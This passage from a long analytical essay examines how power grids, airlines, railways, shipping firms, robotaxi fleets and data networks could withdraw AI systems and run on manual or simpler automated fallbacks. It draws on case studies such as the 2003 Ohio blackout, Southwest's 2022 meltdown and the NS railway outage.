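Rules requiring recent practice would stop busy managers from postponing it. American pilots already have such rules. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot without passengers may still fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly by instruments, which demands more thinking, after six months. An infrastructure operator could require each dispatcher to have planned a shift without AI in the past two or three months. Ordinary time on duty shouldn't count, because the pilots who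 made so many navigation errors had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. CISA advises operators to train staff to stay competent alongside AI, but its training advice sets no minimum hours or intervals.

Involving staff in everyday decisions maintains their skill and awareness. Asking them to approve the AI's output is a weak way to do this, since they can approve without thinking. It would be better for a dispatcher to write down a forecast of the evening peak before seeing the AI's, then compare both with the actual figure the next day. This takes a few minutes and gives the dispatcher the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential. Doing it for every decision would be a mistake. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made each decision themselves and then had to check the computer's as well.

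The comparison also gives managers a record of how well their staff perform without AI. In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods with it switched off. They don't regard every lost skill as harmful, because doctors who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into examining the bowel thoroughly, a change the letter calls "skill reallocation". A dispatcher who has stopped calculating schedules may also have become better at handling storms, but the operator still needs somebody who can produce a schedule when the AI is gone.

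### Jobs that people have never done

Some of this effort would be pointless if no person had ever done the job. Suppose an AI system coordinates 50,000 home batteries and adjusts each of them every few seconds. If a person needed ten seconds to set one battery, setting them all once would take about 139 hours. People have no old skill to preserve here and no reason to learn one, so the fallback has to be simpler automation. Each battery might follow a fixed rule, such as charging when the grid's frequency is high and discharging when it is low, without central coordination.

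Bainbridge reached the same conclusion for failures that develop within seconds, however much the automatic response costs.

The objection applies to fewer jobs than it may seem to, because people often did a coarser version of the work. Before AI recalculated a delivery network's routes every minute, planners drew up fixed routes each morning with some slack. Those routes were less efficient but would still get most parcels delivered. An operator should ask how the company managed without AI, and whether anybody who remembers still works there, before deciding that a job has no manual predecessor.

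Even where simple automation takes over all of the AI's work, staff have new skills to learn. They have to switch the batteries to their fixed rule, check that every battery has switched, and arrange extra reserve power because the rule will perform worse than the AI did. No veteran can teach these skills from memory, but staff can practise them like any other procedure.

Practice won't prepare people to take over a job that is too fast for them, so the job needs a simple automatic fallback. Where engineers can't build one, Bainbridge advised against building the plant if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The equivalent for an infrastructure operator is to leave the job with its existing controller until a fallback for the AI exists.

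## How would a power grid run without its AI?

A power grid would probably stay on if its operator withdrew the AI, because the devices that act within seconds are mostly simple and local. The operator would plan less accurately, so it would have to hold more generation in reserve and send less power between regions. On most days this would only raise costs, but on a hot evening when nearly every plant is already running, there may be no spare generation to hold in reserve.

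### What keeps a grid balanced

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators must always produce as much as customers are using. MRO's *2026 Regional Risk Assessment* (2026), from the body that oversees reliability in the central United States and Canada, warns that an imbalance can destabilize the system or make it collapse. When customers use more than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz (50 in Europe).

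Governors respond within seconds, without instruction from a control room. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the continent's large grids, measures this response. Its *State of Reliability* (2025) reports that generators and other equipment in Texas responded in 2024 with an average of 786 megawatts for every 0.1 hertz that the frequency fell. At that rate, losing a 1,000-megawatt plant would lower the frequency by about 0.13 hertz. If the frequency fell much further, relays would start disconnecting blocks of customers. In the 23 Texas disturbances NERC analysed that year, the frequency stayed more than half a hertz above that point.

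Governors stop the fall but don't bring the frequency back to normal. *Automatic generation control* (AGC) does that, by calculating every few seconds how far an area is out of balance:

imbalance = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × *B* × (actual frequency − 60).

*B* is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, that represents how strongly the area should respond to a change in frequency. Suppose *B* is −100, the area exports 480 megawatts instead of the scheduled 500, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz. The imbalance is −20 − 20 = −40, so the area is 40 megawatts short and AGC signals selected plants to produce more.

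Automatic generation control (AGC) runs without an operator but depends on the control room's computers. If those fail, staff have to telephone the plants. The telephones may fail too, and NERC's *RSTC Agenda June 11 2024* (2024) includes a guideline, then up for approval, on running generators without any communications.

Protective relays work without staff or a control room, but they sometimes operate incorrectly. In 2024 they operated 19,370 times across NERC's regions, and NERC counted 1,085 misoperations, with incorrect settings among the most common causes. An operator that has used AI to choose relay settings therefore has to check those settings after disconnecting the AI.

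### Which jobs AI may take over, and what replaces it

Grid operators mostly discuss using AI to give advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which runs most of Texas's grid, describes uses in forecasting and in real-time recommendations to operators. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, held its first summit on AI in October 2026. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) reports that a PJM board member urged the industry to adopt "responsible optimism". NERC's non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations, published in November 2024, discusses AI as an aid to human operators.

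The table gives rough estimates for a grid where AI has gone further than this but the conventional software still works.

| AI function | Fallback | Time before it is needed | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and sun | Older statistical model, or a similar past day | Hours | More plants in reserve |
| Scheduling power stations | Conventional optimisation program | Hours, up to a day | More fuel |
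| Congestion management (keeping flows within line limits) | Fixed limits that engineers worked out beforehand | About 30 minutes | Less power between regions |
| Voltage control | Local regulators with fixed settings | Seconds to minutes | More energy lost in the lines, lower transfer limits |
| Battery dispatch | Fixed response to frequency | Seconds | More charge held back |

The 30-minute figure for congestion comes from another NERC standard, TOP-001, which requires transmission operators to assess the state of their grid at least that often.

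Forecasting is the easiest function to replace, provided somebody has maintained the older model. Santee Cooper is moving to AI-driven forecasting with Google, according to Utility Dive, and could keep its previous method running alongside at very little cost. Voltage control takes more preparation. Voltage is controlled locally, and two neighbouring regulators with the same target can keep undoing each other's corrections. Engineers normally prevent this by giving the regulators different delays, which they need to set before the AI coordinating the regulators is withdrawn.

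Batteries could cause the most trouble. NERC (2025) reports that on several occasions in 2024, batteries provided up to 100% of the capacity that Texas used for frequency regulation, the constant correction of small imbalances between supply and demand. If one AI system dispatched all those batteries, disconnecting it before the fixed rule was active would remove that capacity all at once. Even with the rule active, a 100-megawatt battery that the AI has run down to 50 megawatt-hours can produce full power for only half an hour.

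### How often do control rooms lose their software?

Grid operators have experience of losing some of their software, though not of losing AI. An *energy management system* (EMS) is the set of programs that control-room staff use to watch and operate the grid. One program, the state estimator, calculates conditions at points that have no meter. Another, contingency analysis, simulates what would happen if a particular line or plant failed next.

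NERC's *RSTC Agenda September 11 2024* (2024) includes an analysis of 263 energy management system (EMS) failures, each lasting at least 30 minutes, that companies reported for 2019 to 2023.

| What failed | Failures | What staff lost |
|---|---|---|
| All monitoring or control | 140 | The ability to see equipment or to switch it remotely |
| State estimator or contingency analysis | 89 | Calculated values, and warnings about the next failure |
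| Remote terminal units | 25 | Sight and control of particular substations |
| Data links to other control centres | 6 | Neighbours' current data |
| AGC | 3 | Automatic correction of imbalances |

None of these failures led to the loss of a generator, a transmission line or any customer's supply. Another 42 followed in 2024, including 27 complete losses, and again no customer lost power. Some had very ordinary causes, such as a broken link between staff in one building and the EMS they were using in another. In some cases, the link broke because a software licence had expired.

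This is a good record, but the failures were short, averaging 77 minutes between 2020 and 2024. At that average, the 42 failures in 2024 add up to about 54 hours for the whole continent, and the chance of a serious storm or plant failure in those hours is small. An operator that withdrew an AI system for six weeks would work without it for 1,008 hours, nearly twenty times as long, and something else would very likely go wrong in that time.

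Withdrawing an AI forecaster is a much milder loss than most of those in the table, as long as the AI is separate from the energy management system (EMS), because operators can still see the grid and open its breakers. If the supplier has built the AI into the EMS, staff may have to choose between keeping a suspect AI and losing their screens.

### What the standards require

NERC's *EOP-008-2* covers the loss of a control centre. Each operator must have a plan for working from a backup and must complete the switch within two hours. The plan must state who has the authority to use it and what staff do during the switch. In 2025, FERC, the federal regulator that approves NERC's standards, still listed this version as approved.

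The standard covers lost functions, so it doesn't clearly apply when the AI still works but staff no longer trust it. It also requires operators to have a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main control centre. That is sensible if the main building floods, but it could hinder withdrawing the AI, because a consistent backup will normally run the same AI and moving there would achieve nothing. An operator could meet the standard and still have no way to work without the AI.

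NERC's *EOP-011-4* (2026) requires operators to have emergency plans and a reliability coordinator, which oversees a wider area, to review those plans for risks between them. If six companies all expected to import power after withdrawing the same AI model, the coordinator could notice the problem during this review, but only if the plans mentioned AI.

Reporting rules have gaps too. Since April 2019, companies have had to report an EMS failure only if a control centre loses all monitoring or all control for 30 minutes. NERC encourages them to report smaller losses, but its counts of those are probably too low. A company that withdrew its AI forecaster for a month would not have to report the withdrawal under this rule, so other operators might never learn how it coped.

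NERC also requires a separate program to check that the alarm software is working. A blackout in 2003 showed why operators need one.

### Ohio, 2003

Just after 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in northern Ohio, stopped working. Nothing indicated the failure, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the company's computer staff learned of server trouble and restarted a server, but didn't check with the operators whether the alarms were working again.

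The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. Its state estimator had given a bad result shortly after noon. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to fix it and then forgot to turn them back on. Because of this and further problems with out-of-date line data, MISO had no reliable analysis until 4:04 p.m.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three large FirstEnergy lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies telephoned to ask what was happening, but FirstEnergy's operators were slow to believe there was a problem because their screens didn't show one. A fourth line disconnected at 4:06 p.m., and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting power to some 50 million people.

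The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had plenty of time to do this in the hour after the first line failed, but they didn't know they needed to.

Withdrawing AI could leave a grid's control room without usable alarms. Suppose the AI filters 5,000 alarms a day down to the 50 that matter. Without it, staff would get either all 5,000, which is more than anyone can read, or none, which they could mistake for a sign that the grid is fine. Before removing the filter, they need a short list of conventional alarms for the most important equipment, and a test alarm to check that the list works.

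### Ukraine, 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at their substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed them by hand, restoring power within about six hours. US government investigators found that the companies were still working under constraints two months later.

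FirstEnergy's operators could still control their equipment but didn't know what to do with it. The Ukrainian staff had lost remote control, but they could see that the breakers were open and knew where each one was. Their older equipment helped because the breakers could still be operated by hand on site.

The Ukrainian crews also had a functioning national grid to reconnect customers to. The attackers had cut customers off without unbalancing the grid, so the crews never had to match supply and demand themselves. Their experience is therefore good evidence that people can replace remote switching for a while, but very weak evidence that they could replace the AI that schedules a whole grid.

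American regulators have jointly studied a harder case, in which companies must restart the grid after a widespread blackout with no energy management system (EMS) or remote switching. According to BIC Magazine's *FERC NERC issue report on grid restoration absent SCADA EMS*, the participating companies expected to manage, but more slowly and with more people in the field.

### Would it work with thousands of small plants?

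Manual operation suits a grid with a few large power sources. A dispatcher can adjust 3,000 megawatts from six power stations with six telephone calls, but people would be far too slow to adjust the same amount from 300,000 home batteries of 10 kilowatts each.

Crews could still switch whole neighbourhoods on and off at the substation, as they did in Ukraine, but they would find it harder to predict the load. Suppose the homes on one circuit use 8 megawatts and their rooftop solar panels produce 5, so the substation normally supplies 3. After an outage, solar equipment typically waits about five minutes before it reconnects. A crew that closes the breaker expecting a load of 3 megawatts will get at least 8, which will drop by 5 when the panels reconnect. If the dispatcher has allowed 3 megawatts for each of 20 circuits, the grid will suddenly be at least 100 megawatts short.

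So a grid full of small batteries and panels could probably repeat the Ukrainian recovery, but only in smaller steps and with more spare power for each step. Every battery and solar inverter would also need a safe fixed rule stored in it in advance, because the attacker may have broken the connection an operator would use to send one.

### Withdrawing AI from a hypothetical grid

Suppose a regional grid expects demand to peak at 9,000 megawatts at 6 p.m. AI does the forecasting, scheduling, congestion management, voltage control and battery dispatch. At 9 a.m. the AI's supplier announces a serious flaw in the model. There is no sign of an attack, so the operator decides to withdraw the AI before the evening rather than immediately.

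The operator first increases the reserves, which must cover the loss of the largest plant (800 megawatts) plus the likely forecast error. At the error rates from the earlier forecasting example, that error grows from 180 megawatts with the AI (2%) to 450 with the older model (5%), so the reserve rises from 980 to 1,250 megawatts.

The lines from the neighbouring region can carry 2,000 megawatts, and the AI has been running them at 95% of that. Staff react more slowly than the AI, so they want to stay at 85%, which reduces imports from 1,900 to 1,700 megawatts.

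| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 9,000 MW | 9,000 MW |
| Reserve | 980 MW | 1,250 MW |
| Imports | 1,900 MW | 1,700 MW |
| Local generation needed | 8,080 MW | 8,550 MW |

Without the AI, the grid needs another 470 megawatts of local generation to serve the same customers. It has 8,300 megawatts ready and a 400-megawatt steam plant that takes eight hours to start. If the operator starts the plant at 9 a.m., it is ready by 5 p.m. and the grid has 150 megawatts to spare. If the operator waits until 2 p.m., the plant will not be ready for the peak and the grid will be 250 megawatts short. The operator would then have to pay factories to use less power, or leave the AI in place overnight with staff approving each command.

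The rest of the day might look like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | Start the steam plant and cancel planned work on important lines |
| 10 a.m. | Run the older forecast and set the larger reserve |
| 11 a.m. | Begin lowering imports, by agreement with the neighbouring operator |
| Noon | Finish a conservative schedule for the evening |
| 1 p.m. | Crews reach 12 key substations |
| 1:30 p.m. | Remove the AI's authority over forecasting and scheduling |
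| 2 p.m. | Remove its authority over congestion |
| 2:30–4 p.m. | Return voltage control to local regulators, one area at a time |
| 4 p.m. | Switch the batteries to their fixed rule, then block the AI's commands |

The conservative schedule can start from how the grid ran on a similar day before it had AI, with extra plants running and the batteries nearly full by late afternoon. Staff should write it while the AI is still in charge, so that they can compare it with the AI's schedule and find the reason for each large difference.

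If a substation's remote link fails, crews on site can report meter readings by telephone and switch equipment, which is one of the measures NERC suggests. When the problem is a flaw in a planning model, the crews are mostly a precaution. Keeping two people at each of 12 substations on three shifts takes 72 person-shifts a day, so a sensible operator would probably send them home after the first evening peak if the remote links had worked.

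The batteries come last because they can cover mistakes in the earlier steps. If the operator suspected an attack, it would reverse the order and block the AI's direct commands to batteries and voltage equipment within minutes, before the extra reserve was ready. Some customers might then lose power. Governors, relays and AGC keep working in either case, unless the attacker has compromised them too.

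### What the spare margin costs

Operators can withdraw the AI only because the 470 megawatts exist, and the longer the AI performs well, the more reasons managers will have to get rid of them. The steam plant is idle nearly every day, and closing it would save money. New factories may connect because the lines can now run at 95%. After a few years of such changes, the grid depends on the AI to meet its ordinary peak. Operators also have less time to take over when lines run closer to their limits, as in the earlier line-loading calculation.

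Keeping a megawatt of generation available costs perhaps $120,000 a year, roughly the price in PJM's recent capacity auctions. At that price, 470 megawatts would cost $56.4m a year. Paying large customers to be ready to cut their use might cost a third as much, or $18.8m.

To see whether either is worth it, suppose the operator has no margin and withdraws the AI for a fortnight in summer. On ten evenings it has to disconnect 470 megawatts of demand for four hours, a total of 18,800 megawatt-hours. If each megawatt-hour of lost supply costs customers $10,000, they lose $188m.

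| Source of the 470 MW | Cost per year | Worthwhile if such a withdrawal happens at least |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations kept available | $56.4m | Once in 3.3 years |
| Customers paid to be ready to cut their use | $18.8m | Once in 10 years |

Nobody knows how often a grid will have to withdraw its AI. Once in ten years seems plausible, because attackers, suppliers, courts and governments can all disrupt the technology, but once in three years would be a lot. Contracts with customers therefore look like the better choice, though factories may be less willing to keep to them by the tenth evening.

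Keeping this margin uses up much of the financial benefit of having AI. If the grid supplies 6,000 megawatts on average and fuel costs $30 a megawatt-hour, it spends about $1.6bn a year on fuel, and an AI that saves 2% of that saves roughly $32m. After paying for the customer contracts, the operator keeps about $13m. If it kept the power stations instead, it would lose $25m a year. Closing them looks far more attractive to the operator, because it saves both the fuel and the $56.4m a year the stations cost to keep, while customers carry the risk of the $188m loss. A regulator who wants the margin to survive will probably have to require it and decide who pays.

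The margin is also shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC found the North American grid stayed reliable in 2025, but that new risks are reducing its margin for error. Breakdowns and other forced outages made 9.2% of conventional generation unavailable that year, a figure that had rarely exceeded 8% before, according to Utility Dive (2026). The hypothetical grid has around 9,500 megawatts of plant installed, so an increase from 8% to 9.2% would remove about 114 megawatts, most of the 150 that the operator had to spare at six o'clock.

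## How would logistics and communications networks run without AI?

Parcels and passengers can usually wait, unlike electricity, so a logistics operator that withdrew its AI could run a smaller, simpler service and queue the remaining work. Communications networks are less able to delay traffic. Without AI, their equipment can still route traffic, but it uses the cables less efficiently, and traffic that doesn't fit is lost. The evidence comes from failures of conventional software, except for one case involving robotaxis in San Francisco.

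### How Southwest lost track of its crews

Southwest Airlines, one of the largest US carriers, cancelled 16,700 flights over the 2022 holiday season, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement Ahead of Southwest Hearing*. The disruption began with a winter storm on December 21. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, testified in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that Southwest had to cancel nearly every flight at Denver and Chicago Midway, its two largest stations, for about a day and a half each. A quarter of its flight crews start and finish work at those airports. Crews generally work three-day assignments across the network, so a crew stuck in Denver on Thursday also left its Friday and Saturday flights in other cities without a crew.

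Southwest used two programs, Baker and SkySolver, to repair its schedule. Baker rerouted aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews, and SkySolver then looked for crews to fly the revised schedule. Murray (2023), in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, testified for the pilots' union that the two programs could produce contradictory plans. Other airlines used SkySolver through the same storm without trouble, which he took as evidence that Southwest's processes were at fault.

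SkySolver kept working, but it relied on current crew locations, and cancellations changed these faster than staff could enter the updates. Crews spent hours on hold trying to report their locations by phone, while schedulers matched people to aircraft with pencil and paper. Southwest had enough pilots, but according to Murray, 1,000 to 2,500 of them a day were travelling as passengers to wherever the airline wanted them next. Southwest also flew 517 empty aircraft to get planes and crews into position, many of them on routes it had cancelled for passengers.

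Schedulers couldn't rebuild the schedule by hand partly because each fix had a deadline. Suppose staff learn four hours before departure that a flight has no crew, and a replacement crew needs two hours' notice. Schedulers then have two hours to find one. If they fix 100 assignments an hour in the order they arrive, they can keep up while fewer than 200 are waiting. Once the queue is longer than that, they still fix 100 an hour, but every fix comes too late. The airline cancels each flight, and the cancellations break more assignments. The earlier backlog formula assumes that old work is still worth doing, but here most of it is worthless. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said the software, too, was having to solve problems that were "already in the past".

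An operator can recover by abandoning today's schedule and planning from a later starting point. On December 26, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days while it moved crews and aircraft to where they belonged. It returned to a full schedule on December 30. Watterson says the reduced schedule ran very smoothly. Murray says the airline cut "with an axe", cancelling flights that seemed to have no crew when very few lacked a captain and a first officer. Both could be right, since a clumsy cut may still be far better than none. Watterson dates the crew-scheduling crisis to December 24, so an earlier cut might have saved a day or two.

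Southwest has since invested mainly in better software. Southwest Airlines (2023) announced an upgrade to its crew program to close a gap revealed by the breakdown. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) describes $112.4m of spending on the airline's control centre, including programs that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Among the ten largest US airlines, Southwest rose from sixth for punctuality in 2022 to third in the first nine months of 2025, and the department waived the last $11m of a $140m penalty in recognition.

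That should help in the next storm, but it won't help if Southwest has to withdraw the software. Southwest has also arranged to call in extra staff at the first sign of a crew backlog. They would be more useful in that case, as long as they can work without the new programs.

### The Dutch railway stops for a day

On Sunday, April 3, 2022, the Dutch passenger railway NS lost the programs that showed where its trains and staff were. *Digitaal gestrand* (2022), an evaluation by the crisis-management institute COT, puts the first reports of the failure at 9:37 a.m. Trains kept running for more than two hours, because they could follow the timetable as long as nothing went wrong. At about 11 a.m., control-centre staff agreed to stop the whole service at the first incident that required a change of plan.

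At 11:54 an overhead line broke at Hoofddorp, on one of the busiest parts of the network, and the stations at Utrecht and Schiphol airport soon had no room for more trains. At noon the duty officer ordered a controlled stop. The minister told parliament that trains continued to the next station so that passengers could get off (Tweede Kamer, 2022). COT considers the stop unavoidable and says it went well, partly because staff had practised it.

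Each NS control post used to keep a "code red table", a physical table on which staff manually tracked the trains and crews stranded there. The tables were gone by 2022, and COT says they would no longer have worked because the timetable had become too complex and too centrally controlled. International trains and the regional companies kept running that Sunday. Their smaller, simpler timetables needed fewer changes, which staff could make by hand.

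The cause was a faulty load balancer, a device that shares traffic among servers. It had reported no error, so engineers took three hours to switch to its backup. The programs then restarted with old data and about 700 messages missing. An automatic refresh failed, and staff began correcting the records by hand. NS first expected to restart trains at 5 p.m., then at 8 p.m., then decided not to restart that day. It might have run a few trains that evening, but it didn't have enough people to do that and prepare Monday's service. Staff spent the night moving trains to the right places, and Monday's timetable was nearly normal.

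FNV, a Dutch union, wrote in its *Open brief aan NS* (2022) that NS could have run a reduced service and had no fallback plan. COT couldn't establish whether a reduced service would have been possible that day, but it agreed that NS had no fallback plan. NS had worked hard to prevent software failures but had not worked out how to run trains during one.

### A timetable simple enough to run by hand

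After the failure, NS considered six simplified timetables for future emergencies. Three were new regional timetables, and three were national ones from an older plan that NS had partly used after a winter storm in February 2021. Railistics' *Afhandeling storingen en hervatten vervoersdiensten door NS*, an outside review, found all six broadly realistic but unfinished. The table combines them into four groups.

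| Timetable | Who controls it | Service | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run whatever is possible, with or without national priorities | Five regional centres | A train wherever there is a crew, a vehicle and clear track | Perhaps an hour |
| Regional shuttles | Five regional centres | Regular trains back and forth over short routes | At least two hours |
| National stopping service | National control | 136 train services an hour, or 272 at double frequency | Decision the day before |
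| Basic national timetable | National control | Mostly stopping trains, with some intercity trains | Decision the day before |

Only the regional plans could have helped on the day of a sudden failure. An operator that knows a day ahead that it will withdraw an AI scheduler could use any of the plans.

Shuttles are easier to run by hand because each one runs mostly independently of the others. In a normal timetable, a departure may need a train, a driver and a conductor that all arrive from different places. If each is on time 90% of the time, independently, all three are there for 73% of departures (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the crew stays with its train all day, the figure is close to 90%, and a late shuttle mostly delays only its own later trips. A dispatcher can also plan the service on one sheet of paper. With 30 minutes' travel each way and ten minutes at each end, a round trip takes 80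 minutes, so three trains are enough for a half-hourly service.

Designing the timetable is harder than running it. NS says its intercity trains wear out their brakes and motors if they stop at stations less than 7 km apart, so they can't simply replace local trains. Staff told Railistics that Utrecht, the central hub, was no longer suitable for turning trains round because its tracks had been simplified, a change that presumably made sense for normal traffic. Railistics expected that getting the shuttle plan into working order would take at least a year, and more likely two.

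When only a few trains run, they can also attract more passengers than they can carry. Railistics says NS would have to advise people not to travel. The planners of the national stopping service left out some direct connections, such as Amsterdam to Utrecht, because those routes would have been too popular. Making journeys inconvenient is a crude way to limit demand, but it doesn't require software.

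The Swiss railway SBB told Railistics that it would rather stop completely and restart in good order than improvise a service. That is reasonable for a failure of a few hours, but much less convincing for a withdrawal that may last weeks, because a railway can't stay shut until engineers trust the AI again.

ProRail, which manages the Dutch tracks, recommended going further by simplifying the normal timetable. According to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2022), NS refused because passengers would have longer journeys and more changes every day. NS preferred to keep the complex timetable and prepare a simple one for emergencies. Groenewegen (2022), in *Verbeteraanpak n.a.v. onderzoek naar IT-storing 3 april 2022*, promised a plan for developing the shuttles by October 1, 2022. In a later letter, FNV complained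 that NS was still investigating and asked what NS would do in the meantime.

An operator withdrawing an AI scheduler should probably run a smaller timetable rather than have staff reproduce the AI's timetable by hand. Southwest ran a third of its schedule while it recovered, and people at NS asked COT for prepared timetables at 25% or 40% of normal. These figures come from only two companies but are a sensible starting point for planning. The smaller timetable has to be prepared beforehand, with trains, crews and turning places already assigned.

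### Maersk works by hand for ten days

On June 27, 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through the computers of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, and made them unusable. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* reports that the company worked manually for ten days while it reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications. According to Ti Insight, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that volume dropped by only 20% and that staff handled the rest by hand.

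This was a remark at a conference, not a published measurement, and the company's accounts suggest a longer disruption. Running at 80% for ten days would lose two days' volume, about 2% of a quarter, and several of those days fell in June, before the third quarter began. The company's statement, reproduced in CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller*, attributes a 2.5% fall in its container line's volumes from July to September to the recovery from the attack. Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017) says the world market grew by 5% in the same quarter. The attack cost $250m to $300m, mostly in July and August. The computers were therefore rebuilt in ten days, but customers probably took longer to come back.

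Even if the true figure was well below 80%, it was far above the share that NATS staff managed in 2023, when they processed 60 flight plans an hour out of as many as 800. The likely reason is that container bookings can wait longer than flight plans. If a container is booked five days before its ship sails and clerks fall a day behind, the ship can still leave full, but a flight plan that arrives a day late is useless. Ships already at sea could also keep going without new instructions from the office.

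The cyberattack on Maersk wiped out nearly all copies of the data that controlled who could log in to its network. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline before the attack. An operator of an AI-run service should deliberately keep an offline copy of its orders, customer contacts and login data rather than rely on similar luck.

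### When robotaxis stop together

Vehicle fleets that AI already drives have a different problem, because there may be nobody in the vehicles to take over. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed.

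In this case the AI still worked, but there weren't enough people to give it the help it relied on. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car sends one help request an hour, and each request takes a person 30 seconds to answer. Seven people can handle that. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests an hour per car, the fleet needs 67 people. An operator who responds to doubts about an AI by requiring human approval for more of its decisions could cause a similar backlog of requests.

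Stopping a robotaxi is less safe than stopping a train on protected track, because a car standing in a junction may block an ambulance. If the operator has time, it should stop accepting passengers, let each car finish its trip, and have it park off the road. If the operator no longer trusts the AI to do even that, people have to collect the cars. Forty drivers who each need half an hour per car would take ten hours to clear 800 cars. The operator could reduce the obstruction by withdrawing the AI one district at a time, starting with roads that emergency vehicles use.

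### Switching off Google's traffic optimiser

Communications networks have an established fallback for their planning software, called *shortest-path routing*. *Routers*, the devices that pass each small packet of data toward its destination, exchange information about which links are working, and each calculates the shortest path to every destination. This works without a central computer, so it can continue if the planning software is withdrawn. The drawback is that traffic crowds onto the shortest route while longer ones have spare capacity.

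A central optimiser can spread traffic across routes. Suppose two routes connect a pair of cities and each can carry 100 gigabits a second. If demand is 150, shortest-path routing puts everything on one route and a third of the traffic doesn't fit. The optimiser could send 75 along each.

Google's B4 network, which links its data centres around the world, uses both ordinary routing protocols and an optimiser, which is conventional software, not AI. Jain, Kumar and colleagues described the network in a 2013 paper, *B4*. Each switch holds two tables of forwarding rules. The routing protocols keep one filled with shortest paths at all times, and the optimiser writes its routes into the other, which takes precedence. If engineers disable the optimiser and remove its rules, which Jain and colleagues call a "big red button", traffic follows the shortest paths that are already there.

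The design has most of what an operator would want when withdrawing an AI system. The fallback is always running, so nobody has to start it. It gets its information from the links, not the optimiser. Google had shortest-path routing working before it added the optimiser, so its engineers had experience running the network in its fallback state.

Pressing the button reduces the network's capacity. With a day of real traffic, the optimiser let the network carry 14% more on average than shortest-path routing, so switching the optimiser off would lose about 12% (1 − 1/1.14). But the average understates the loss at busy times. Jain and colleagues give the example of a large data copy that runs for eight hours once a week and needs half the capacity of the shortest route. Moving it to another route improves average use by only about 5%, yet it halves the capacity that Google has to build. If engineers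 press the button during those eight hours, far more than 12% of the traffic on that route may not fit, so they should postpone the copy first.

Later designs limit how much of a network one optimiser can affect. In 2023, Meta described how it divides its backbone into parallel networks, each with its own controller. Engineers can move traffic off one network, change its software and bring it back while the others carry the load. This kind of staged reversion would work well for withdrawing an AI optimiser, provided the other controllers don't run the same suspect model.

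Switches can also keep following their last instructions for a while after they lose their controller. On June 2, 2019, Google's maintenance software mistakenly shut down the programs controlling parts of its network. The network ran normally for several minutes before routes began to disappear. That was too little time for engineers to diagnose the fault, and their tools had to compete with other traffic on the congested network. Some users had problems for more than four hours.

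### When repair staff depend on the broken network

Two larger failures, neither involving AI, show how much worse this can get. On October 4, 2021, a maintenance command at Meta disconnected the backbone between its data centres, after a bug in the program that should have blocked the command let it through. Meta's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they stopped advertising their routes to the internet, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

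Meta's engineers couldn't reach the equipment remotely because their usual connection ran over the same backbone. Many of their internal tools had also stopped working. Meta had to send people to the data centres, where tight physical security slowed them down. Once the backbone was working, the engineers restored services gradually, because a sudden return of all the traffic could have overloaded the electrical equipment and caused new crashes.

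Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, had an even longer outage on July 8, 2022. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers, which then overloaded and crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day. The mobile and fixed-line services shared the same core network, so both went down together in a common-mode failure.

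Rogers's staff used the company's own network, so the outage cut off their phones and home internet. They couldn't easily talk to one another or log in to the routers, and some had to travel to sites where they could connect directly. Rogers had to distribute SIM cards from its competitors, and it took roughly 14 hours to find the cause. NS had a small version of the same problem in April 2022, when some of its crisis staff couldn't get to Utrecht because the trains had stopped.

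| What staff need | How they lost it | What to provide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to the equipment | Meta's and Rogers's remote access used the failed network | A small repair network over another company's lines |
| A way to talk | Rogers staff had Rogers phones | Phones from a different carrier, or satellite phones |
| Working tools and logins | Meta's internal tools failed along with its address servers | Local accounts, and instructions stored offline |
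| A way into the building | Meta's security delayed engineers; NS staff relied on trains | Authorised staff nearby, with keys and transport |

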